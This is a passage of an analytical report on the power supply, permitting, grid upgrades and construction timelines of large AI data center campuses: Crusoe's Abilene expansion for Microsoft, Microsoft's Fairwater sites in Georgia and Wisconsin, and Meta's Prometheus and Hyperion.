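Abilene's gas turbines had an air permit before they were installed, unlike xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality authorized the Abilene turbines on January 22, 2025. According to Cleanview, Crusoe applied that same month, so the review took at most three weeks. Mississippi's review of xAI's permanent plant took about seven months.

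Texas could move that quickly because the developers used minor permits, which require no environmental study, public notice or comment period. Floodlight compares them to the permits that dry cleaners and auto body shops use. The site's permits together allow its turbines and diesel generators to emit more than 1.6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, along with 1,000 tons of other air pollutants. Emissions would be far lower if the plant ran only as backup.

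A year after getting the minor permits, the developers applied for a major permit for 41 more turbines and 18 more generators. Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the EPA, told Floodlight that the equipment under both the minor and major permits belonged in one application. EPA policy discourages companies from splitting a project to avoid a full review, and in its handbooks the agency calls minor permits that precede a major one "sham permits". TCEQ did not address the case directly, but said it issues only permits that comply with state and federal rules.

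The later turbines have turned out to belong to a separate project with a different customer, which weakens Buckheit's objection. But Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI were already discussing an expansion in mid-2025, only months after the first permit. Omaira Garcia, who lives about 500 yards from the existing plant, learned of the data center after construction had begun, and heard about the 41 additional turbines from Floodlight's reporters.

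### The expansion that went to Microsoft

Talks in 2025 about enlarging the campus from 1.2 GW to about 2 GW had collapsed by early March 2026. Insurance Journal reported that people familiar with the talks blamed disagreements over financing and OpenAI's frequently changing forecasts of its needs. Sachin Katti, who runs OpenAI's computing infrastructure, said the company had considered expanding but "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations". The two accounts are compatible. OpenAI had more than half a dozen other American sites in development, and its 4.5 GW agreement with Oracle stayed in place.

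Crusoe had already begun clearing the land in November 2025, so it needed another tenant. According to the same people, Nvidia paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit and helped it court Meta because Nvidia wanted the buildings to hold its chips rather than AMD's. On March 27, Crusoe announced that the tenant would be Microsoft. Under the original plan for Abilene, Microsoft would have been an intermediary between Oracle and OpenAI.

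The expansion has two 336 MW buildings, each more than three times the size of an existing one. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* projects that they will use Nvidia's Rubin chips and hold the equivalent of 1,481,000 H100s. That would be 45% more computing capacity than the eight existing buildings have, with 18% less IT power.

Microsoft's buildings will have their own 900 MW power plant. The buildings would need 806 MW at peak if the peak PUE is 1.2 and 941 MW if it is 1.4, so the plant could power all or nearly all of the expansion. Because the existing substations have almost no spare capacity, the plant looks like a long-term main supply. According to TCEQ's plain-language summary of Crusoe's major permit application, the extra generation is for data center buildings on the site, and proposed emissions include 760 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, with catalytic controls.

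Crusoe may have already ordered many of the turbines. It ordered 29 LM2500s from GE Vernova in December 2024 and June 2025, and the existing plant uses five. Cleanview suggested that most or all of the 29 could be for Abilene, assuming gas capacity would match the original campus's 1.2 GW. The remaining 24 would produce about 820 MW, which fits the Microsoft plant better, but Crusoe has not said where it will install them.

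Published totals for the enlarged site differ because they count different things. Crusoe's 2.1 GW is the original 1.2 GW plus the 900 MW expansion. Construction Digest gives 1.5 GW, close to the sum of the two IT power estimates (1,496 MW). Epoch AI lists the expansion as a separate data center owned by Microsoft, although under its rule of thumb, neighboring buildings with the same facility operator can count as one campus.

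Microsoft's new buildings will not add load before the middle of 2027. Sacra reports a mid-2027 target for the first building. Epoch AI uses the completion dates in regulatory filings, which are September 17 and November 11, 2027, and Construction Digest expects the phase to be finished that December. Building 4 of the existing campus was finished at least two months after its filed date. A two-month delay would push Microsoft's second building into January 2028.

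## Microsoft's Fairwater: two distant sites built to one design

Fairwater is a data-center design that Microsoft has so far put into operation at two sites more than 1,000 km apart. One is in Fayetteville, Georgia, south of Atlanta, and the other is in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, south of Milwaukee. Epoch AI puts their IT power at 636 MW and 369 MW, respectively. Both run on electricity from the local utility, and neither appears to have used stopgap power.

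The design packs chips as close together as possible so that signals travel less distance between them. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), the buildings have two stories, which shortens the cables, and each rack holds up to 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and uses about 140 kW. A closed loop of liquid carries heat from the chips to a central chiller plant. All the chips in a Fairwater data center share one network and can work on a single job.

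### Fayetteville: two pairs of buildings

QTS, a developer owned by the investment firm Blackstone, builds the Georgia data centers and leases them to Microsoft. QTS bought 615 acres for $154 million and unveiled its plans in August 2022 under the code name Project Excalibur. Microsoft would say only that its data center was in Fayetteville. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) worked out the location from city records, which showed only one site in town with a permit for data-center occupancy.

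Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* dates the first land clearing to April 9, 2023. The city issued a certificate of occupancy for the first building in May 2025 and a completion certificate on September 25. Operation began in October, according to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. Building 1 looked ready before then, but Epoch AI waited for building 2 before counting the site as operational because the design pairs them, so first power could have come a few months earlier.

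The timeline has only two steps, shown here with facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2:

| Date | Buildings added | Computing capacity (H100e) | IT power | Peak facility power | Ramp rate since the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 14, 2025 | 1–2 | 388,000 | 321 MW | 385 MW | – |
| June 14, 2026 | 3–4 | 769,000 | 636 MW | 763 MW | 39 MW a month |

Epoch AI's earlier estimates of computing capacity were slightly lower, at 370,000 and 740,000 H100e. Even at the lower figure, Fayetteville was the world's largest AI data center for ten weeks, until New Carlisle's second block opened in December 2025. The campus still has less than the gigawatt of facility power that Epoch AI had forecast for March 2026.

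The first step is better documented than the second. Bob Sherrier, an attorney at the Southern Environmental Law Center, cited a trade report that two buildings on the campus would use 340 MW (Sherrier, 2025, *Motion for Commission Oversight of New Large Load Customer Contracts*), which is close to Epoch AI's figures for the first pair. The June 2026 date for the second step is an estimate. The latest satellite image Epoch AI lists, from mid-May, shows equipment still lying around building 4, which seemed to be in commissioning.

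QTS has two more buildings under way at the campus, but Epoch AI doesn't know who will use them. If Microsoft takes them and they resemble the first four, its IT power there would rise to about 950 MW.

### Mount Pleasant: a pause, then one very large building

Microsoft owns the Wisconsin campus, on land where the electronics manufacturer Foxconn once planned a factory. Crews began clearing the land in July 2023. Microsoft's *Mount Pleasant datacenter project update* records the schedule from that month, which had the first buildings finished in late 2026 and preparations for operation afterward. Foundation work started in November 2023, and steelwork had begun by February 2024.

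In early January 2025, Microsoft paused the second phase, saying it wanted to evaluate the project's scope and "recent changes in technology" that might affect the design, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Microsoft Pauses Construction on Second Phase of Wisconsin Data Center* (2025). Construction Briefing reported that the pause covered early work on sites of 791 and 115 acres, while the first phase continued on a separate 215 acres. Major work on the second phase resumed about ten months later, on November 1, 2025.

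The pause did not obviously delay the first data center. On April 15, 2026, Microsoft acknowledged complaints from neighbors about a humming sound they had noticed as the company brought equipment online "over the past several weeks" (Microsoft, 2026, *Update on our investigation of humming sound at our Mount Pleasant datacenter*). First power therefore probably came in March. Chief executive Satya Nadella then announced that the site was going live, but Insight on Business' *Microsoft bringing Mount Pleasant data center online* described startup activities and "limited operations". Microsoft (2026) reported that the data center was fully operational by June 23.

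Microsoft called this ahead of schedule. It was about six months ahead of the 2023 schedule, but later than some of the target dates set after that. In January 2025 the first phase was due to be finished that year, and in September 2025 Microsoft promised in *Made in Wisconsin* to have it online in early 2026.

Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* gives one completed step and two projected ones, with facility power again at a peak PUE of 1.2:

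| Date | Buildings added | Computing capacity (H100e) | IT power | Peak facility power | Ramp rate since the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 16, 2026 | 1 | 446,000 | 369 MW | 443 MW | – |
| February 20, 2027 (projected) | 2 | 889,000 | 737 MW | 884 MW | 36 MW a month |
| May 13, 2028 (projected) | 3–11 | 4,528,000 | 2,263 MW | 2,716 MW | 104 MW a month |

Other figures for the first building are similar. CRN's *Microsoft Unveils 'World's Most Powerful AI Datacenter,' President Brad Smith Says* gives a capacity of 337.6 MW but does not specify whether that includes cooling. Lockwood identifies the site as a 450 MW project, which would fit the facility power in the table.

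Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in June that Wisconsin was home to the world's most powerful supercomputer, but Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's Fayetteville site had 72% more computing capacity. Smith's claim makes more sense if he meant a single building. Microsoft also says the Wisconsin facility will house hundreds of thousands of chips. That number probably includes later buildings, since 369 MW is enough for at most 190,000 chips at 140 kW per rack.

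Epoch AI's projected date for building 2 looks about a year too early. Microsoft expects to complete its second facility in early 2028. Building 1 took 29 months from the start of foundation work to first operation, and the same interval from November 2025 would end in April 2028. Epoch AI based its date partly on the gap between land clearing at the two buildings, which does not account for the pause. It also relied on a Microsoft statement about finishing the "southern datacenter buildings" by late 2026, but in the original schedule that phrase referred to the first phase.

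Some evidence suggests an earlier opening. Epoch AI saw a foundation at building 2 in September 2025, before the restart, and an almost complete main shell in May 2026. Microsoft's permit application also describes the second data center as two buildings, so one could open in 2027 and the other in 2028.

The 2028 figure of 2,263 MW is the largest that Epoch AI projects for any campus it tracks, and the least certain number in the table. It depends on nine buildings that were still at the grading stage in May 2026, and on an assumed construction time of two years. The nine would average 170 MW each, less than half as much as building 1, because Microsoft has replaced its original layout for that part of the site. Epoch AI expects them to provide about 2,400 H100e per megawatt, twice as many as building 1, which implies a newer generation of chips. Microsoft may expand further, as the village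 board has approved up to 15 data centers, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Microsoft Finishes Constructing Mount Pleasant Data Center, Plans More* (2026).

### Why capacity arrives in large steps

Microsoft's smallest addition of power so far is 315 MW, whereas Amazon can add 57 MW at New Carlisle by finishing one building. A Fairwater data center has a shared cooling system and a single network, so much of the equipment has to be ready before a large job can run across it.

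Power grows more smoothly than the tables show, because technicians bring racks online over weeks or months. Epoch AI counts all 369 MW at Mount Pleasant from April 16, but Microsoft seems to have started turning on equipment there in March and finished in June. If that took 100 days, the building added an average of about 110 MW a month. The campus will then add no more power until building 2 opens, perhaps almost two years later.

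At Fayetteville, the main uncertainty is when the second pair opened. If it opened two months later than Epoch AI estimates, the ramp rate would be 32 MW a month instead of 39.

Fayetteville reached its first step 919 days after land clearing and Mount Pleasant 1,007 days after, roughly twice as long as New Carlisle or Abilene took. The size of the buildings must explain part of this. Another reason is that work began in 2023, before Nvidia announced the Blackwell chips in March 2024, so a faster builder would have had to wait for them or install an older generation.

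### Relying on the grid instead of backup

A conventional data center guards against power failure with batteries that take over within milliseconds (an uninterruptible power supply, or UPS), diesel generators that follow, and two separate power connections to each rack. Microsoft says it could omit all three for the AI chips at Fayetteville because the utility supply there is so dependable. Omitting them saved money and construction time.

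Microsoft says the site can achieve "4×9 availability at 3×9 cost". Four nines means that power is available 99.99% of the time, which allows about 53 minutes of outage a year. Three nines, or 99.9%, allows almost nine hours. Microsoft has not published an outage record to support its claim.

Training tolerates outages better than most computing does. Engineers save copies of a model as it trains, and after a failure they can restart from the latest copy. They lose the work done since that copy was saved, plus the time needed to restart a very large cluster. An outage is more serious when the chips are serving users, and Microsoft also intends to use Fairwater sites for that.

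The campus does have permits for diesel generators. Lagunas (2024), a review by Georgia's environmental regulator, lists 235 across seven buildings, with a combined capacity of 523 to 580 MW depending on the generator model. Microsoft's statement covers only the AI chips, so the permits don't contradict it. The generators may back up cooling, storage and network equipment, or other tenants' buildings, and QTS may not have installed them all.

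The diesel generators could not have served as stopgap power, because the permit limits the whole campus to 670,000 gallons of diesel a year. Lagunas (2023) calculated that this would run the 205 generators in the original plan for an average of 19.5 hours each. A year's allowance would power Microsoft's first two buildings at peak load for about a day.

Mount Pleasant also has little backup power. Microsoft's *Construction Permit Application (MKE16/17 Data Center) and Modification of MKE 3B Permit* (2024) lists 39 main generators of 3 MW each for the first data center. Together they can supply 117 MW, about 26% of building 1's peak demand. The application proposes the same number for the second data center and describes all of them as emergency equipment. Neither site's permit documents include gas turbines.

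This sets Fairwater apart from Colossus 2, where xAI provided its own main power supply. Microsoft's expansion at Abilene, however, will have an on-site gas plant.

### Smoothing the power swings

When many thousands of chips train a model, their power use rises and falls together, because they all calculate at once and then many of them wait while they exchange results. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) explains that a chip's power can drop from its peak to idle within milliseconds. Across a large site, such swings disturb the grid's voltage and frequency and can damage transformers and generators. They matter more at a site without a UPS, which would absorb some of them before they reached the utility.

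Microsoft developed three remedies with its suppliers:

- Software gives the chips extra work during quiet periods, so their power use doesn't fall as far.
- The chips enforce power thresholds of their own.
- Energy storage at the site covers the remaining fluctuations without using excess power.

Extra work is the easiest to add but wastes electricity on calculations nobody needs. Ardestani and colleagues provide independent evidence that it works. They tested a similar program on one of Meta's training clusters and found that it completely removed the pulses caused by training. They rejected a version that would have responded to events within the training job because it required too many changes to PyTorch, the standard software for building AI models.

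Storage avoids the waste but requires more hardware. Jensen and colleagues built a system that combines electrical filters with batteries at each rack, and it kept power variations within grid limits without changing the training software. Their prototype was rated at 10 kW, one-fourteenth the power of a Fairwater rack. Microsoft has not published measurements from either Fairwater site, so it is not known how much each of its three methods contributes.

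### What Georgia Power had to build

Georgia lets large new customers choose their electricity supplier, and QTS chose Georgia Power, the state's largest utility. The head of the county's development authority told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (*The data center boom is transforming Georgia*, 2026) that the county had expected a different utility and that the choice required additional power infrastructure.

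The main addition was a substation called Ashley Park, on an existing 500-kilovolt line. Two large transformers there lower the voltage to 230 kilovolts, and two new lines of about six miles each carry the power to the campus's own substations. State planning documents, which Sherrier reproduces, give June 2023 as the start date and April 1, 2026, as the date by which the customer needed the connection.

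Microsoft's first two buildings opened about six months before that date. Bloomberg (2024) reported in December 2024 that the lines had not yet been built and that their route would affect more than 100 properties. By May 2026, 230-kilovolt lines stood along a road in Fayetteville, and a resident said they had gone up within the past year. Georgia Power may have finished at least one line early, or temporarily supplied the first buildings from older lines. The exact date isn't public, so it is unclear how much of the wait was due to the grid.

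A second project, Georgia Power's planned 35-mile, 500-kilovolt line from Ashley Park to its Wansley power plant, has caused more conflict. The utility is adding gas turbines and batteries at Wansley. According to the planning documents, the line is scheduled for 2029 and will prevent overloads when other equipment is out of service. Fortune (2026) reported that the utility was still approaching landowners along the route in July 2026. One family would lose about a third of its two-acre property. Georgia Power says it forces sales in less than 1% of its land deals.

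The Fayetteville campus reached 636 MW without the Wansley line, so it evidently doesn't need the line in normal conditions. The line would help when another part of the grid fails, which matters because Microsoft has given up most of its own backup there.

Georgia Power says the line will not serve any single customer. Sherrier argues that the QTS campus clearly caused the need for both projects, and estimates from the prices of similar work elsewhere that together they will cost about $319 million. Georgia Power keeps its own estimates secret. It told regulators that its offers to large customers recover all the local costs of serving them and a share of the wider costs. Sherrier objects that the company made its offer to QTS before the 35-mile line appeared in any public plan, so outsiders cannot check whether the price covered the line.

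### What We Energies had to build

In Wisconsin the first building opened well before the major grid projects were complete. The local utility, We Energies, planned a substation on Microsoft's land in early 2024. In a larger project, American Transmission Co. (ATC), which owns the region's high-voltage lines, is building two more substations, Jupiter and Cosmos, and several 345-kilovolt lines to connect them to the grid. The Public Service Commission of Wisconsin's *Racine County Western Feed Project* puts the cost at $594 million to $622 million. The commission approved the project in May 2025, with the lines due by December 2026 and the substations by June 2028.

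Building 1 must therefore run on grid equipment that was already there or that We Energies added at the site. The timing is tighter for the later buildings. Epoch AI expects all nine buildings to be running a month before the substations are due, and a delay at either one could postpone hundreds of megawatts.

We Energies also needs new power plants. State regulators approved two gas plants totaling about 1,200 MW and costing nearly $1.5 billion, according to Clean Wisconsin's *PSC approves plan to power AI data center with gas plants*. The environmental group says Microsoft's campus accounts for much of the demand. The larger plant, at Oak Creek, was still under construction when the utility's parent company reported its 2025 results, according to a transcript from StatementDog. Existing plants must have supplied building 1 when it opened. We Energies has proposed another almost 3 GW of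 solar, gas and batteries, which would come online in 2028 and 2029 (Energy Central's *We Energies hopes to add almost 3GW to the electric grid*).

Demand has grown more slowly than grid planners expected. MISO, the regional grid operator, was planning for 1,480 MW of Microsoft load at Mount Pleasant in 2026. Building 1 needs at most about 443 MW, or 30% of that.

Because of such gaps, regulators want Microsoft to commit to paying. In April 2026 the state commission revised We Energies' rates for data centers to protect existing customers (Public Service Commission of Wisconsin, 2026, *PSC Overhauls We Energies' Data Center Tariff*). ATC and We Energies then proposed a minimum transmission charge, which would cover all the capacity requested for the campus even if Microsoft used less. The charge would run for 15 years after the last necessary line or substation enters service (Wisconsin Public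 Radio, 2026, *American Transmission Co., We Energies Seek State Approval for Data Center Costs*). The Citizens Utility Board, a consumer group, said it was still checking whether the plan does what the companies claim.

We Energies' rate plan, as first proposed, would also let the utility cut power to very large customers when the grid is under stress, Wisconsin Public Radio reported. A deep cut would force Microsoft to slow or stop most of its chips, because its generators can supply only a quarter of its peak load.

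### The link between the sites

Microsoft connects the Fairwater sites through a dedicated fiber-optic network, the AI WAN (wide area network), meant to let data centers in different states work on the same training job. It has added 120,000 miles of fiber across the country, some newly laid and some converted from fiber it already owned.

Training across the two sites is difficult because the chips must coordinate constantly. Each chip processes a slice of the data and shares its results with the others before they update the model together, so one slow connection leaves the other chips idle. Light in a glass fiber takes about 5 milliseconds to cover the 1,070 km between Fayetteville and Mount Pleasant, even on a straight route, but only about a millionth of a second to cross a large building. Adding fiber increases the amount of data the link can carry without shortening that delay.

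The sites don't always have to be so closely synchronized, because developing a model now includes separate stages, such as generating artificial training data and fine-tuning, that Microsoft can assign to different places. The company says the network allows "nearly real-time" cooperation on training, but its announcements include no measurements of a job run across both sites.

Microsoft accepts this complication mainly because of land and electricity. Its general manager for Azure infrastructure, Alistair Speirs, told The Wall Street Journal (2025) that spreading out demand lets the company grow without overloading any one utility's grid.

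This report doesn't count the two sites as one campus. They are much farther apart than Epoch AI's 10 km rule of thumb allows, even though a network links them. Together they have 1,005 MW of IT power and 1,215,000 H100e, which would rank third in the world by power and second by computing capacity if they were one campus. Those totals are relevant to how large a model Microsoft could train, but no utility has had to deliver a gigawatt to either site. At peak, Georgia Power must supply about 763 MW to one and We Energies about 443 MW to the other.

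## Meta's Prometheus and Hyperion: tents in Ohio, new power plants in Louisiana

Meta is building its two largest AI campuses in opposite ways. At Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, it puts chips into whatever space it can get soonest, including its own halls, rented halls and rows of weatherproof tents. Private gas plants power the tents. At Hyperion, in Richland Parish, Louisiana, Meta is building a campus from scratch among farm fields, and the utility Entergy is building power plants to serve it. Epoch AI puts Prometheus at 676 MW of IT power at the end of November 2026, when Hyperion probably had none.

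### A campus of halls and tents

Meta broke ground on its first New Albany data center in 2017, according to Cleanview's *Meta New Albany (Socrates)*. Prometheus is newer and stretches the full length of the town's business park. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* numbers 27 buildings, which fall into five groups:

| Buildings | Type | Power supply | IT power | In operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Conventional halls, at least one of them rented | Grid | 368 MW | October 2025 – January 2026 |
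| 7–12 | Tents | Socrates South gas plant | 154 MW | Four by August 2026, two by November (forecast) |
| 13–15 | Halls rented from Vantage | Probably the grid | 192 MW | January – July 2027 (projected) |
| 16–21 | Tents | Socrates North gas plant | 154 MW | November 2026 (forecast) |
| 22–27 | Tents | Socrates the Younger gas plant | 154 MW | July 2028 (projected) |

The conventional halls gave Meta a head start. Crews began clearing land for buildings 1 and 2 in April 2022, more than three years before Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described Prometheus as the world's first AI cluster above a gigawatt. Building 5 belongs to the developer QTS, which also leases the Fayetteville site to Microsoft. According to ITPro, SemiAnalysis judged in July 2025 that mixing owned and rented buildings lets Meta ramp up faster.

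It isn't obvious which buildings belong to Prometheus. Epoch AI originally included five of Meta's older data centers in New Albany because it thought Meta had refitted them with 129,000 H100 chips. In April 2026 it removed all five, along with the first tent on the site, after an industry expert said that Meta had refitted different data centers and that the tent was not for AI. The change cut the campus's projected computing capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e.

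Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* uses a broader count that includes capacity Meta rents elsewhere in the region and connects to the campus by a dedicated network. It credits this mix of campus and rented capacity with getting Meta to 1 GW well ahead of a normal construction schedule. By Epoch AI's figures, the campus alone hasn't reached 1 GW. Its 676 MW of IT power corresponds to 811 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2, or 946 MW at 1.4.

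### What a tent saves and what it gives up

Each tent holds about 26 MW of IT power, less than half as much as one of Amazon's buildings at New Carlisle. Meta fills the tents with prefabricated power and cooling modules, so crews have less to build on site.

Meta's tents go up quickly. Epoch AI's images show crews starting to clear land for the northern tents on June 1, 2025. One tent had a complete roof by October 14, 135 days later, and five had roofs by January 18, 2026. The first seven buildings at Amazon's New Carlisle campus took about 11 months to reach the same stage, but they hold three times as much IT power as those five tents. Meta therefore had its first shell ready sooner, but Amazon roofed more megawatts per month.

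Putting up a shell quickly helps only if the power arrives in time. Epoch AI usually assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished. On that assumption, those five tents would have started around June 17, 2026, 381 days after crews began clearing the land. Instead, they had to wait for power from Socrates North. If they started at the end of November, as Epoch AI forecast, they took 547 days. New Carlisle and Abilene, which used permanent buildings, each took 500 days or less.

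Meta's tents have no backup diesel generators, which Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes as a calculated trade of traditional redundancy for speed. They also have no grid connection to fall back on, because the gas plants that serve them are off the grid. Microsoft left out backup for its AI chips at Fayetteville because it trusted the utility, whereas Meta relies on a single power plant next door.

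The plants have spare capacity. Cleanview reports that each of the first two has 30 generating units that can produce up to 258 MW in the weather they were designed for, although each plant's official rating is 200 MW. Six tents need about 185 MW at full load if the peak PUE is 1.2. With the remaining 73 MW, a plant could lose three of its largest turbines, at about 22 MW each, and still power all six tents, though the margin would be smaller on a hot day.

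Each plant also has 45 battery containers. Cleanview estimates their output at 86 MW per plant, assuming they are the same Tesla model that Meta uses at its data center in Bowling Green, Ohio. The batteries can make up for a failed turbine, as at Colossus 2, but they can't power six fully loaded tents by themselves, so all six would lose power if a gas pipeline failed.

### A gigawatt that moved to 2027

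Epoch AI has rewritten its chronology of Prometheus since the summer. Its current version runs as follows, with facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2:

| Date | Buildings added | Computing capacity (H100e) | IT power | Peak facility power | Ramp rate since the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 14, 2025 | 1 | 87,000 | 76 MW | 91 MW | – |
| January 18, 2026 | 2–6 | 419,000 | 368 MW | 442 MW | 93 MW a month |
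| August 31, 2026 | 7–10 | 536,000 | 471 MW | 565 MW | 14 MW a month |
| November 30, 2026 (forecast) | 11–12, 16–21 | 770,000 | 676 MW | 811 MW | 69 MW a month |
| July 14, 2027 (projected) | 13–15 | 989,000 | 868 MW | 1,042 MW | 26 MW a month |
| July 1, 2028 (projected) | 22–27 | 1,164,000 | 1,022 MW | 1,226 MW | 13 MW a month |

First power came by mid-October 2025 and possibly a few weeks earlier. Epoch AI's notes list building 4 as operating from September 20, a date set by Epoch's default rule, but Epoch's running total stays at zero until October 14. The January increase may also have been more gradual than it looks, since the five halls could have opened at any time between the two satellite images.

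The older version, from June 2026, showed a much steadier climb:

| Date | H100e, June version | H100e, current version |
|---|---|---|
| October 14, 2025 | 92,000 | 87,000 |
| January 18, 2026 | 410,000 | 419,000 |
| March 12, 2026 | 490,000 | 419,000 |
| May 18, 2026 | 680,000 | 419,000 |
| May 28, 2026 | 760,000 | 419,000 |
| October 1, 2026 | 1,000,000 (forecast) | 536,000 |

The two versions agree until January and then differ because of the tents. On May 18, buildings 7–11 looked structurally complete, but construction continued around them and at Socrates South. Epoch AI now counts them as not yet running on that date. Prometheus therefore added no power between January and the summer, as Abilene added none between December and May.

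Epoch AI's June data ranked Prometheus as the world's largest AI data center by computing capacity from February 27 and again from May 28. In the revised data, Prometheus never held first place, because New Carlisle was ahead of it on both dates. Epoch AI now expects Prometheus to reach a gigawatt of facility power in July 2027 instead of May 2026.

The August figure rests on unusually direct evidence, whereas most satellite estimates show only that equipment is in place. On August 31 the company RAAD flew a drone with an infrared camera over the southern tents. The video showed heat coming from the roof vents of buildings 7–10 but not from those of buildings 11 and 12. At the power plant, gas turbines with a combined rating of 138.8 MW were running, or 69% of the plant's 200 MW. That is close to the share of tents giving off heat, which was four of six, or 67%.

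The November figure is less well supported. Epoch AI lists 676 MW in its end-of-November ranking, but that is a forecast it made by October 2, when it last updated the campus's page. The forecast assumed that both gas plants would be running by November 30 and that the eight remaining tents they serve would start with them.

The first assumption has support from Williams, the pipeline company that built the plants. It said on November 2 that the Socrates project had come fully online ahead of schedule, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Williams Companies Beats Q3 2026 Revenue by 10%, Eyes Upper EBITDA Range* (2026). The second assumption is less certain, because Socrates South had been in service for about a month when the drone found two of its six tents cold. Those tents no longer lacked electricity, but Meta may still have been installing or testing chips.

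If two of the northern tents also started late, Prometheus would have had about 625 MW at the end of November, slightly less than Microsoft's Fayetteville site, which had 636 MW.

### AEP Ohio's pause and the Socrates gas plants

AEP Ohio, the utility that serves New Albany, stopped signing up new data centers in central Ohio in March 2023 because its transmission lines there were nearing capacity. The pause lasted until the summer of 2025, when state regulators approved new terms that make data centers pay for most of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less.

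The pause may help explain why Meta decided to generate its own power. The application for Socrates South went to the Ohio Power Siting Board, which approves large power plants, in the first quarter of 2025, while the pause was still in force. Buildings 1 and 2 were already under construction when the pause began, so Meta had probably secured grid power for them before then. The pause can't be the only reason, though, because the application for Socrates the Younger came in 2026, after the pause had ended. Meta presumably still couldn't get enough grid power soon enough.

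A Williams subsidiary, Will-Power OH, builds and runs the plants, and a Meta affiliate called Sidecat uses all the electricity. The board's approvals and the actual or planned starting dates are:

| Plant | Rated capacity | Approved | In service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socrates South | 200 MW | June 9, 2025 | Late July 2026 |
| Socrates North | 200 MW | September 18, 2025 | By November 2, 2026 |
| Socrates the Younger | 250 MW | June 2026 | Third quarter of 2028 (planned) |

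The first two plants are 200 MW each, according to Gas Processing News' *OPSB approves construction of Licking County (U.S.) natural gas-fired power plant* (2025) and the Ohio Power Siting Board's *OPSB authorizes construction of Licking County power plant* (2025). The third is 250 MW, according to Knox Pages' *OPSB authorizes construction of Licking County power plant* (2026), which brings the approved total to 650 MW. But Williams' contract for the third plant covers 340 MW of generation, according to Argus Media's *Williams to supply gas, power to meet Ohio demand* (2026), which would make the total 740 MW. A figure of 700 MW has also been reported, and it may be a rounded mixture of different kinds of capacity.

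The 340 MW could be the capacity of the installed equipment, since the first two plants also have more equipment than their rating requires. It could also be the output of the plant's battery, mistaken for that of the plant. Will-Power OH's *Notice of Proposed Major Utility Facility* describes a battery that can deliver 339 MW for two hours, while the board's announcement gives 116 MW.

The equipment at the first two plants is a mixture of models from three product families. Cleanview, working from the permit documents, lists these units for each plant:

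- nine Solar Turbines PGM 130 turbines, 140 MW in total
- three Solar Turbines Titan 250 turbines, 67 MW
- three Siemens Energy SGT-400 turbines, 39 MW
- 15 Caterpillar reciprocating engines, 30 MW

These add up to 276 MW. Global Energy Monitor's *Socrates South Power Generation Project* lists only two of the Titan 250s but higher ratings for most of the other equipment, for a total of 284.5 MW. Williams may have chosen so many small units partly because it could get them quickly from several sources. Using small units also limits how much power is lost when one breaks down. Each site has room for another mobile turbine in case of an outage.

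Williams built the plants quickly and on schedule. Its *Socrates Power Solution Facilities* gives a target of starting them in the third and fourth quarters of 2026. On an August 4 earnings call, Williams (2026) said the first 200 MW had entered service the week before, less than 18 months after the deal. Both plants took at most about 13 and a half months from board approval to service. Meta still had to wait for power for its tents because it could put them up faster than Williams could build a power plant.

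The mismatch could get worse, because the last six tents could stand without power for almost two years. Five had roofs by May 18, 2026, and all six looked complete by the end of August. Their power plant is not due until the third quarter of 2028, more than two years after its approval. Epoch AI calls its July 2028 date for opening the tents conservative, and Meta could open them sooner if it found another supply, such as the grid.

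It is unclear whether the Socrates plants count as stopgap power. Meta signed for ten years with an option to extend, far longer than the 12 months that Mississippi allowed xAI's trailer-mounted turbines. But Cleanview expects Meta to connect the tents to the grid eventually, perhaps when the contract ends, because its other buildings on the campus already use the grid. Meta is not the only company in New Albany taking this approach. Farm and Dairy's *Ohio Power Siting Board approves fifth natural gas power plant* reported that Socrates the Younger is the fifth off-grid gas plant the board has approved there.

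Meta has also signed several nuclear deals that Cleanview counts as part of Meta's strategy for Prometheus. They include 2.1 GW from existing Vistra plants in Ohio and Pennsylvania, a 20-year contract for the output of a Constellation plant in Illinois, and a planned 1.2 GW Oklo campus in southern Ohio that might start around 2030. None of these could have powered the tents in 2026, because the existing plants feed the grid, which doesn't reach the tents, and Oklo's reactors haven't been built.

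### No known computing at Hyperion

Hyperion stands on 2,250 acres of formerly state-owned land at Holly Ridge, in northeastern Louisiana, beside fields and an elementary school with 200 students (Anderson (2025), in *In Rural Louisiana, Meta’s New Data Center Promises Growth*). Meta announced it in December 2024 as a $10 billion project. The chronology in Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* has no running computers yet:

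| Date | State of the site | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| December 20, 2024 | Crews begin clearing land | 0 MW |
| October 19, 2025 | Foundations under way for the main buildings | 0 MW |
| April 19, 2026 | Roofs finished on buildings 1 and 2, with cooling well advanced; work in progress on 3 and 6 | 0 MW |
| December 1, 2026 (planned) | Grid equipment in service for a 1.8 GW load | 0 MW |
| January 1, 2028 (projected) | First phase running | 1,632 MW |

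The entry for December 1, 2026, lists the data center as still not operational, but this is a forecast. Epoch AI last updated the record on September 21, and its latest high-resolution image is from April. Under Epoch AI's 150-day rule, buildings 1 and 2 could have been ready in mid-September, but it instead used the 2028 date from a Meta blog post.

A better reason to think Hyperion was still idle is that the site had no known power supply for a large load until the new grid equipment entered service. Epoch AI's record mentions no temporary turbines there, though they would have been visible from above, as they were in Memphis and Southaven. A small test load is possible, but hundreds of megawatts of computing at Hyperion before December 2026 is very unlikely.

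In July 2025, ITPro reported that Hyperion's 1.5 GW first phase would come online in 2026. The current projection is at least a year later. The campus would take 1,107 days from first land clearing to first operation, slightly longer than Microsoft's Mount Pleasant site and more than twice as long as New Carlisle.

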